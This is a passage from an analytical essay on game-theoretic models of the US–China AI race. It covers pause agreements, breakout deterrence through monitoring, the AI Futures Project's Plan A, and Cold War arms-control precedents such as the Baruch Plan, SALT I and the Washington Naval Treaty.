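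In the model, a race with both countries at level two is safer than a race with one at level two and the other at level one, when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. In one example, a laggard that deploys its best technology runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster. Once it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful with a 1 per cent risk. It also has less reason to gamble, because it now has a fair chance of reaching level three first.

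If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard waits and the tied race is more dangerous. These results complicate the plan to extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. China might give up if it were much further behind, but if it were moderately behind and still capable, it might take risks that it would avoid as an equal. Stafford and colleagues use only three knowledge levels, so they cannot say how many months separate the two cases. They suggest that reducing enmity may be better than trying to adjust the gap.

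In the model, partial improvements in safety can also increase the overall risk. In an example with low enmity, neither country deploys its most powerful technology while one of them is behind if the risk of disaster from deploying it is above about 20 per cent. If researchers reduce that risk to below 17 per cent, both countries deploy at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. When enmity is high, countries often deploy anyway, so better safety lowers the overall risk. American and Chinese experts who share safety methods would therefore do the most good if the methods were very effective or if both countries were already taking the risk.

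### Newer models

Several models from 2025 and 2026 treat AI competition as a choice between racing and holding back. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two identical countries decide whether to accelerate. They are more likely to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk; otherwise, cooperation becomes more stable. Because the countries are identical, the model covers parity but not the effect of a narrowing gap.

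Roussel and colleagues do include a gap. Racing in their model carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racing country wins. They measure the cost of that catastrophe, C, in multiples of the value of winning safely. Their formulas, with the settings they use for bitter rivals and little technological uncertainty, give these thresholds:

| Gap | Leader's chance of winning if both pause | C above which a joint pause can hold | C above which a joint pause is the only stable outcome |
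|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

At exact parity, a joint pause can hold even if both governments consider a catastrophe only 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. With a wider gap, they have to fear catastrophe more, because the follower would probably remain second after a pause and is therefore harder to persuade. But at parity, a race is also stable when that ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, which is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Parity makes a joint pause acceptable to both countries at a lower level of fear, but it also makes the pause depend on trust.

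*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rivals that can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible when the more capable rival gets ahead of that research. In one example, racing is the only lasting pattern when the disaster rate is below 0.5 per unit of time. Between 0.5 and 1, the rivals may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable.

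Under the cautious strategy, the leader waits for its rival to catch up, and then both advance together. In the middle range, waiting is worthwhile only if the rival is close enough to catch up soon, so a narrow gap helps. If the rivals can keep new models secret for a time before releasing them, restraint in part of this range lasts only if that time is short. In the one-shot models, competitors use information about a close rival mainly to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Here they can also use it to check whether the rival is holding back.

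Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies and say only that it might apply to the United States and China. The companies in the model lose only their future profits in a disaster. Governments would presumably also care about the wider damage, which would make restraint easier.

The gap can also be too small for some bargains. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a deal in which the leader shares some of its older discoveries and the follower gives up trying to build the most powerful AI. In one high-stakes example, both accept when the follower is two discoveries behind. If the follower is only one behind, it prefers to keep racing, and if it is three or more behind, the leader sees too little threat to keep sharing. The leader keeps its promise because the follower could resume racing. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once American victory is certain lacks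 this incentive.

### How well the models fit the United States and China

**A single winner.** In the original model, the race ends when one team builds its AI, and only that team's precautions matter. In reality, the US and China have each kept going after the other's releases, and either could cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well, both sides take fewer precautions, because each bears the full disadvantage of its own but gets only part of the benefit. If both sides' precautions count equally and e is 0.4, safety falls by a fifth in the version where neither team knows its own capability or the other's. But a race without a final winner might be less intense, since a country that fell behind could recover.

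The original race model assumes that each side chooses only once. American and Chinese developers release new AI models every few months, so each side can see what the other did and respond. This favours cooperation more than the original race model suggests, provided that neither side expects one particular release to settle the contest. If either did, the two governments would be back in a race with only one choice each, just when the danger was greatest.

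**Two unitary teams.** *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. Extra teams matter because they tend to narrow the gap between first and second place. With e = 0.4 and known capabilities between 0 and 0.4, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 67 per cent risk of disaster for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

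The two closest competitors may also be from the same country, as the American releases of November 2026 suggest. A wider lead over China would not ease the pressure American companies put on each other. An agreement with Beijing would ease it only if Washington also made American companies comply.

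## A model of a pause agreement between near-equals

A pause agreement has to last for years, and during that time either country might secretly resume work while the other keeps to the agreement, which Gan calls a breakout. The response window is the time a country has to detect and answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. Gan models how long that window would be, how it would shrink during a pause, and what happens to it when the two countries are nearly equal.

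### Plan A

Gan tests the model on Plan A, a proposal that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, released in July 2026. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot stop superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They let AI improve gradually, pause in 2035 when it reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its compute, trains models only in data centres that the other can inspect, and makes its research public. During the pause, large numbers of expert-level AI systems work on making more powerful ones safe.

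Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he and his colleagues put the chance of something like the plan happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it did, he would expect about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

### Why a follower slows down as it catches up

Gan explains the 12-month catch-up time with a simple equation for the follower's monthly progress:

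a + δG

Here a is the progress from its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader stops, G shrinks towards zero and only a remains.

If a stays constant, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

The ratio u is the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate of progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower has been keeping pace, the raw lead is G / (a + δG), so the catch-up time is (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u times that lead.

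The inputs come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American raw lead at four to eight months and the catch-up time at about a year. A raw lead of six months is half the catch-up time, which requires u to be about 3.9. At that value, diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

At first, such a follower closes about 17 per cent of the original gap per month. After six months, 31 per cent of the gap remains. The follower needs another six months to close the rest, and by the end it is closing only about 3 per cent of the original gap per month.

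The diffusion share is sensitive to the raw lead. With the same 12-month catch-up time, it would be 94 per cent for a raw lead of four months and 58 per cent for a lead of eight. In Gan's full model, which also lets research speed up over time, the share is 81 per cent.

### What a pause is worth, alone or together

Gan estimates the risk of catastrophe during the period between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The risk comes both from using powerful models and from training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both risks, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the risk at every later stage by almost two-thirds.

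| What the two countries do | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

The leader can cut the risk by 51 percentage points by pausing alone for 12 months, and a joint pause of the same length cuts it by only two more. The agreement is valuable because it allows a longer pause. A leader acting alone would have to end its pause after 12 months, when the follower catches up.

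Near-parity therefore makes an agreement more valuable, because it shortens the time the leader can pause alone without losing its lead. This supports the joint-limit argument, although a lead of months can still be very valuable if the leader uses it for safety work.

These estimates assume that the danger ends when one country completes the period, perhaps because it uses its AI to protect everyone. If the danger continues until both countries finish, the risk is 99 per cent in a race, 94 per cent after the leader's 12-month pause and 79 per cent after a joint pause of 24 months. Most of the remaining danger comes from the follower, whose safety research Gan assumes is half as productive as the leader's. If it were equally productive, the risk after the leader's 12-month pause would fall from 94 to 62 per cent. If the follower instead kept its weaker programme but adopted half of the leader's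 safety progress, the risk would fall to 47 per cent. Sharing safety research could therefore reduce the risk more than a joint pause.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. AI Futures Project suggests that American companies might have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Gan estimates that if China kept racing, such a rule would cut the risk from 80 to 41 per cent. A monthly limit on risk, which resembles the regime AI Futures Project considers ideal, would instead raise the risk to 97 per cent. That limit slows the leader mainly near the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a less careful follower catch up.

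Kokotajlo now favours starting with American regulation and then inviting China to match it. He told 80,000 Hours that slowing American progress may be the most effective way to slow Chinese progress, because so much Chinese progress comes from copying. This is the same mechanism as Gan's diffusion, and it means the United States would give up less by slowing modestly on its own than one would expect from the size of its lead alone.

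### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan's agreement game adds monitoring to the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section and keeps the same payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one breaks out and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the one that waits gets 0.6.

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, the average number of times per month that inspectors would discover a breakout. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, and each then chooses whether to comply or cheat. When inspectors discover a breakout within the response window, the other country can restart its programme, which leaves both with the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because continuing to wait would give that country only 0.6.

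With a response window of w months, a cheat escapes discovery with probability e^(−mw). Its expected payoff before monitoring costs is

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

Compliance pays 2.5, so cheating does not pay if e^(−mw) is at most 1.5/2.2. This means that

mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

Both countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating, so 27m can be no more than 1.5, and m can be no more than 0.0556. The two conditions are compatible only if

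w ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The critical window is the minimum time a country must have to respond for the agreement to be worthwhile. With less time, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than either side gains from the agreement.

At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, so m must be at least 0.032. At that minimum, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout, and monitoring would use up 0.86 of each country's gain of 1.5.

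Deterrence at this level requires only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, because a country that is caught loses so much. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both governments spent the most they would accept, a breakout at the start would succeed about half the time. To cut that to 10 per cent, each country would have to spend 5.2, more than three times its gain. The bargain may satisfy a government that weighs average payoffs, but not one that refuses to take a large chance of falling permanently behind.

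### Why the agreement runs out of time

Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a breakout that starts later moves faster. In the main example, compute doubles every six months and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. The capability gap does not change while both countries comply, but the follower would need less time to close it.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries per month) | Each country's payoff after paying for it |
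|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the agreement would be worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from an open race. An inspection system that is fast enough at first can also become too slow. If inspectors need ten months to discover a breakout, they would catch it in time if it began on the first day, but not if it began a year later.

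The agreement ends sooner if a country takes longer to respond. It lasts until month 14.8 if a country needs one month to restart its programme, and until month 10.9 if it needs two. It also lasts until month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as the main example allows, but the plan assumes that compute grows more slowly in those years. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a Forethought essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, quotes a supplement to the plan that implies a doubling time of one to three years from 2034 to 2040. If compute doubled every 18 months and the follower still needed 12 months to catch up at the start, Gan's equations would put the last date at about four years. That is much closer to the 60 months Plan A needs, but it still falls short.

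### When the rivals are closer in compute

In Gan's main example, the follower depends heavily on diffusion. A follower with more compute does more of its own research, which continues at full strength as the gap closes. In the table, the follower is always six months behind and keeping pace when the pause begins, except in the last row, where it has the leader's full research capacity.

| Follower | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
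|---|---|---|
| Main example: 81% of progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% from diffusion | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| No diffusion, half the leader's compute | 6.0 | Cannot start |
| No diffusion, the leader's compute | 4.4 | Cannot start |

A follower with equal compute catches up in less than six months because it has more compute now than the leader had when it made the same progress. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. That monitoring would cost each country about 2.3, more than the 1.5 the agreement is worth, so they would not sign it.

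In every row, it takes a 32 per cent chance of discovery to deter a cheat. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, inspectors do not have to catch a larger share of cheats when the gap is narrower. But in this model a narrower gap gives them less time to catch each one, and faster detection costs more.

In the main example, the follower's own research is as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, close to McGuire's figure of 2 per cent for Chinese production. But Chinese laboratories also use imported chips and foreign data centres, so the example may understate what they can do alone. If China had an eleventh of American compute, as Anthropic's cited estimate has it, and both countries used their chips equally well, China would be close to the second row of the table, where the agreement fails after eight months.

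A longer lead in capability can make up for a smaller lead in compute. Without diffusion, an agreement can start only if a follower with equal compute is at least 11.6 months behind. The minimum gap falls to 7.3 months if the follower has half the leader's compute and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter. Near-parity in models is therefore much less of an obstacle to an agreement while China remains far behind in chips.

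### When the rivals have equal models

If both countries have equally capable models, a breakout puts the cheat ahead immediately. If being ahead at all were decisive, the other country would have no time to respond, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead a cheat would need. Let Δ be the number of months of full-speed progress, measured from the start of the pause, that would give it a decisive advantage. The response window after d months of pause is

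(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

where γ is the growth rate of research speed. At the start, the window equals Δ. After a year, research is twice as fast, so a lead that would have taken 12 months to build takes only seven.

| Lead that would be decisive (months of full-speed progress) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| 6 | Cannot start |
| 9 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 12.4 |
| 18 | 22.8 |

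An agreement between equals can thus hold for a time if a small advantage is not decisive. Aschenbrenner disagrees with Goldstein and Salib about whether it is. If he is right that a few months' head start could decide the race, equals could not sustain a pause at this cost of monitoring.

In Gan's model, an agreement between two countries with the same response window is easiest to keep when they would have equal shares of control over the technology, all else being equal. The main example assumes that an open race would give each country half of the control, which puts the last date at month 18.9. If the leader expected 55 per cent, the follower would gain less from cooperating and more from a successful breakout, and the last date would move to month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it would be month 2.9.

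This complicates McGuire's argument for extending the American lead to 18 or 24 months. A longer lead would give the United States more time to respond if China broke out of the agreement. But if it also made the United States more likely to win an open race, China would have less reason to keep the agreement. Gan calculates the two effects separately, so the model does not show which would be stronger.

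The United States, as the leader, might cheat too. The main example gives China a fixed 12 months to respond to an American breakout, but growing compute would speed up an American programme as well as a Chinese one. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the United States a decisive advantage, China's time to respond shrinks faster than America's, and the agreement lasts only until month 12.4.

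### Buying more time

If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, and the agreement in the main example can last until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the leader restarts. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start.

Cheaper monitoring can determine whether near-equals reach an agreement. A follower with the leader's compute needs 4.4 months to catch up, which is longer than the 3.45-month minimum, so the two countries could now sign. But by Gan's formula, this window would fall below 3.45 months after about five months of pause.

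An agreement could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research, with inspectors checking that they do. This would make cooperation safer and so more valuable, though it would not slow a breakout. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month joint pause, matched safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent.

When Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game, each country's payoff from cooperating rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both governments will pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5. This benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the price of monitoring by more than 27 per cent. Matched research would still not be enough when the follower has equal compute, because 4.4 months is shorter than the critical window.

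The United States could lengthen its window by reducing diffusion. Gan finds that halving the diffusion rate extends the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5. Protecting models from theft and copying could thus help at least as much as some chip controls. If diffusion were halved, the leader could pause alone for 15.2 months, and the risk after that pause would be 18 per cent instead of 29.

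### How far to trust the dates

No evidence supports the values that Gan gives to survival and control, and the dates change considerably with them. If control were worth six times as much as survival instead of four, the critical window would be 8.6 months and the agreement would end after about a year. If it were worth only twice as much, a successful breakout would be worth no more than cooperation, so neither country would be tempted to attempt one.

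The price of monitoring is also invented, and it covers only resources, not the secrets inspectors might learn. It may be too high, since 80,000 Hours reports that verification equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. Inspectors with constant access to every large data centre should also discover that a country had restarted its whole programme far sooner than the 18 to 31 months in Gan's main example.

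A small hidden programme would be harder to find but also slower. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the plan's designers think the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They estimate that a secret project using the remaining chips would need more than a decade to build a decisive advantage.

The risk estimates start from a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in a full-speed programme, a figure that AI Futures Project gave only "for the sake of example". When Gan replaces the game's risks of 10 per cent for a joint pause and 40 per cent for a race with the simulated risks of 2.3 and 80 per cent, the agreement becomes harder to start.

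With an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the threat to restart is no longer believable. Racing is worth −0.2 to each country and continuing to wait is worth at least zero, so a country that discovers a breakout would rather do nothing, and a potential cheat knows this. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. After 6.1 months, restarting becomes better than waiting, and monitoring can then deter a breakout until month 10.4. The two countries would therefore have to get through the first six months without a believable threat.

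A lower risk does not solve the problem. If a full-speed programme carries a 25 per cent risk, the threat to resume racing is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts until month 5.3. In this model, governments need to fear a race enough to pay for inspections, but not so much that they would never resume it.

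The most important assumption may be that a paused country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader's frozen models. But even if the leader waits the full 36 months to restart, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses top experts, in month 39.6, because it has much more compute. If finishing first is what matters, a leader with that much more compute has much less to fear from a breakout. A leader whose rival had equal compute would lack this protection.

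The game also covers one round of decisions at a time. Governments that expected to renew the agreement repeatedly would have more reason to keep it, but false alarms could end it. Even when cooperation can hold, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, so each government still has to believe the other will comply.

### Plan A would make the countries more alike

Davidson's main objection to Plan A is that it holds back software while companies build more data centres, the same growth in compute that limits Gan's agreement. If the plan collapsed, both countries could use all that hardware in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very rapidly.

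According to Forethought, compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* replied that some experiments take a fixed time, however much compute researchers have. Gan's assumption about research speed also implies a smaller speedup, with an explosion about ten times faster by 2033 and a hundred times faster by 2040. Even a tenfold speedup would leave governments very little time to react.

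Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them a code. If the agreement broke down, each country could destroy what the other had built since signing, and the race would resume from roughly where it had stopped.

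Davidson doubts that a government would carry this out. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between racing, with both countries keeping their data centres, and retaliating, with both losing them and much of their economies. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these losses are deliberate, because they stop governments from using the threat in trade disputes. He expects governments to accept them only to prevent something worse, and acknowledges that they might let a rival proceed if they thought its programme was probably safe. Gan's game has the same weakness, since monitoring is useless if the victim would rather not respond.

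The plan would also greatly narrow the gap between China and the United States. Forethought reports that before the agreement the United States would have about 80 per cent of the world's compute and China 8 per cent. By 2040 the shares would be 35 and 20 per cent, raising China's compute from a tenth of the American total to more than half. China would also have access to all published American research. In Gan's model, a six-month lag is too short to support an agreement at the baseline cost once the follower can keep pace using only half the leader's compute. The longer Plan A succeeded, therefore, the more it would need cheaper monitoring or a believable threat of destruction.

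Davidson suggests the opposite, which is to stop building chips and data centres and let software improve slowly. In Gan's model, this would stop the catch-up time from falling, because it falls only as compute grows. Kokotajlo considers Davidson's proposal a reasonable alternative, but argues that governments cannot undo the discovery of a better algorithm and that safer methods may need much more compute.

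China's main reason to accept Plan A is that it would turn a race China is losing into what Astral Codex Ten calls "an enforced tie". That reason weakens if China catches up without an agreement. A member of the Plan A team conceded this in the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want an agreement. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side, while Americans may see no need for a deal as long as they lead. Near-parity could therefore make the United States more willing to agree and China less willing.

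He also thinks American chip controls have probably made a deal less likely. Smuggling could leave the Chinese government unable to account for all the chips in China, so it could not prove compliance even if it wanted to. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

According to the original post in that discussion, Plan A specifies how each country could cripple the other's economy but not how they would settle disagreements before resorting to that. A missile launch is a clear signal to governments, but experts might disagree about whether a training method was dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might even destroy the data centres to gain an advantage.

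In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that better information about the risks would persuade China to join an agreement. China's leaders might understand the risks fully and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a shared system that exposes research and limits military development. China's gain from cooperating would then be much smaller than the 1.5 in Gan's game. It could even be negative, and cheaper inspections could not make up for that.

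## Nuclear arms talks under American monopoly and under parity

Writers on AI often use the Cold War to judge whether China would accept limits while it is behind. *Before parity*, an essay in China Books Review, compares China to the Soviet Union and predicts no credible talks on control until Beijing has comparable capabilities. It makes this claim in a single sentence and cites no Cold War negotiation to support it.

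The claim can mean that parity is necessary for an agreement, or only that it helps. If parity is necessary, there should be no case of a weaker country accepting a serious limit from a stronger one. Three negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and an earlier one about battleships, give some evidence on both versions.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it had very few, and its forces in Europe were too small to stop a Soviet invasion. Government science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

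A group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. It would spread the plants across several countries, so that no country would gain much if the arrangement collapsed. Plan A's rules for locating data centres have a similar purpose.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. According to his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a control system was working. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Baruch stressed speed because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, an early estimate of how long other countries would have to respond.

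The order of the steps favoured Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up nothing comparable at that stage. Washington could then have abandoned the process, keeping valuable intelligence and all its bombs. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington was asking to see both first.

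Soviet negotiators argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Their proposal would have banned atomic weapons and required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months. It kept the UN Security Council veto and left punishment of violators to each country's laws.

On 31 December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

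This outcome fits the claim about parity, but Zaidi and Dafoe think several other factors also worked against the plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway finds that Stalin followed the negotiations closely, but cautions that this does not mean he thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet proposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

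The monopoly also made Americans less interested in a deal. Many officials thought the monopoly would last for years and give them diplomatic power. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that Soviet industry was too primitive to catch up quickly. This is a problem for the leverage argument, because a long lead may make a country less willing to bargain even if it gives the country more to offer.

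Zaidi and Dafoe list five very different circumstances in which international control might have succeeded. One is parity in both nuclear and conventional forces. Two others involve American dominance, with the Soviet Union accepting a junior position in one and the United States stopping the Soviet programme by force in the other.

### The Partial Test Ban, 1963

By 1963 the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal, but the United States had several times as many warheads. The two countries and Britain still agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so an agreement did not require overall parity.

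Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, points out that the Soviet Union had by then caught up in atmospheric testing. Under President Eisenhower, the United States had sought a ban that would stop Soviet scientists from collecting the data they needed to make warheads small enough for missiles. On this account, the parity that mattered was in the activity the treaty restricted. That is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because historians can usually find some respect in which two signatories were level.

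The ease of detecting tests explains the treaty's terms at least as well. Each country could detect atmospheric explosions from outside the other's territory. Underground explosions could be hard to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspections on Soviet soil. Moscow saw compulsory inspections as a cover for spying, and the two sides could not agree on how many to allow. They left underground tests out of the treaty and went on conducting them.

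The ban was also much less demanding than the Baruch Plan. Neither country had to give up a weapon or stop designing new ones.

### SALT I, 1972

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was approaching the United States in numbers of nuclear weapons. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, produced a treaty restricting missile defences and a five-year agreement on offensive missiles. The second agreement froze the number of launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives these figures:

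| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

Each country could reach its higher submarine limit only by scrapping older launchers. The Soviet Union started with 2,358 launchers of these kinds and the United States with 1,710, so the agreement let the Soviet Union keep 38 per cent more.

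Washington accepted this partly because the agreement did not limit warheads or bombers. The United States was already deploying missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets. According to Maurer, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told President Nixon privately that the United States could stay ahead cheaply by making its missiles more accurate.

The agreement was also valuable to Washington because its limit of 62 Soviet missile submarines stopped a build-up that the United States could not match at the time. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) put Soviet production at eight or nine of these submarines a year, enough to reach 80 to 85 within five years. The next American class would not be ready before 1978.

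Parity in 1972 meant that the United States and the Soviet Union were each ahead in something different. The balance in AI is somewhat similar, since Chinese models are close to American ones but the United States has far more compute. Each government could therefore accept a limit that looked unequal if it did not restrict what that government valued most.

SALT I required no inspections. In the official text, reprinted in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), each country promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", mainly satellites, or hide launchers from them. The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could see silos and submarines but could not count the missiles. The United States wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles, which were hard to verify. The Soviet Union refused, and the agreement left them out.

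The United States proposed freezing both sides' nuclear arsenals in 1964 without success, but a similar proposal succeeded in 1972. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the different outcomes to better satellites, which made inspections unnecessary. But a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union far behind the United States, and by 1972 a freeze would no longer do so. Because both satellites and the nuclear balance changed between the two negotiations, comparing them cannot show which change mattered more.

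Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger also wanted an agreement as part of a wider relaxation of tensions, according to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*. The agreement did not end the arms race. *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations* argues that it even encouraged a large build-up of weapons.

### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

After the First World War, the leading naval powers signed a treaty that set unequal limits on their capital ships (battleships and similar large warships). The United States and Britain were each allowed 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, or 60 per cent of the American total, and France and Italy 175,000 each. In return for Japan's lower limit, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their fortifications at many of their Pacific bases, which made Japan safer in its own waters.

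Coe and Vaynman explain why the Washington treaty needed no inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could report on them. The British Admiralty expected to hear about any new battleship before long. If a country cheated, its rivals would therefore have plenty of time to respond. The Washington treaty and the later London treaties restrained the building of large warships until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Japan and Germany led both countries to abandon naval limits.

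The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Only thorough inspections could have shown that a country was complying. Britain feared that inspections would reveal its dangerously low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

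| Negotiation | Balance of forces | Result | Main way of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | No agreement | International ownership and inspection |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Large American superiority | Narrow agreement | Detection from a distance |
| SALT I, 1972 | Rough parity, with different strengths | Five-year freeze on launchers | Satellites |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan weaker than the US and Britain | Fixed, unequal limits | Spies and public information |

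Governments reached an agreement in all three cases where they could check compliance without entering each other's territory, but only one of those cases involved parity. The naval treaty shows that a weaker country may accept a lower limit if it receives something in return.

A similar bargain over AI chips would start from a much wider gap. If China has an eleventh of American compute, a freeze at current levels would hold it at about 9 per cent, compared with Japan's 60 per cent in the naval ratio. Under Plan A, China would have 57 per cent as much compute as the United States by 2040, close to Japan's naval share. Beijing would have much more reason to accept 57 per cent than 9 per cent.

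### Enough inspection, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections expose secrets, such as where a country's weapons are, how well its defences work or how to overthrow its government. If the inspections one side needs would endanger the other, no agreement is possible.

Their model has one country that might secretly build weapons and another that monitors it. In each period, secret work succeeds with probability λ and costs k. Success is worth G more to the cheat than being caught and punished. The agreement saves the two countries S in total by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the monitoring country can use these savings to reward compliance. Let τ be the probability of detecting secret work that has not yet succeeded. If the future counts almost as much as the present, cheating does not pay when

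[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected loss of the reward, which the other country withdraws if the secret work either succeeds and becomes visible or fails and is detected. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

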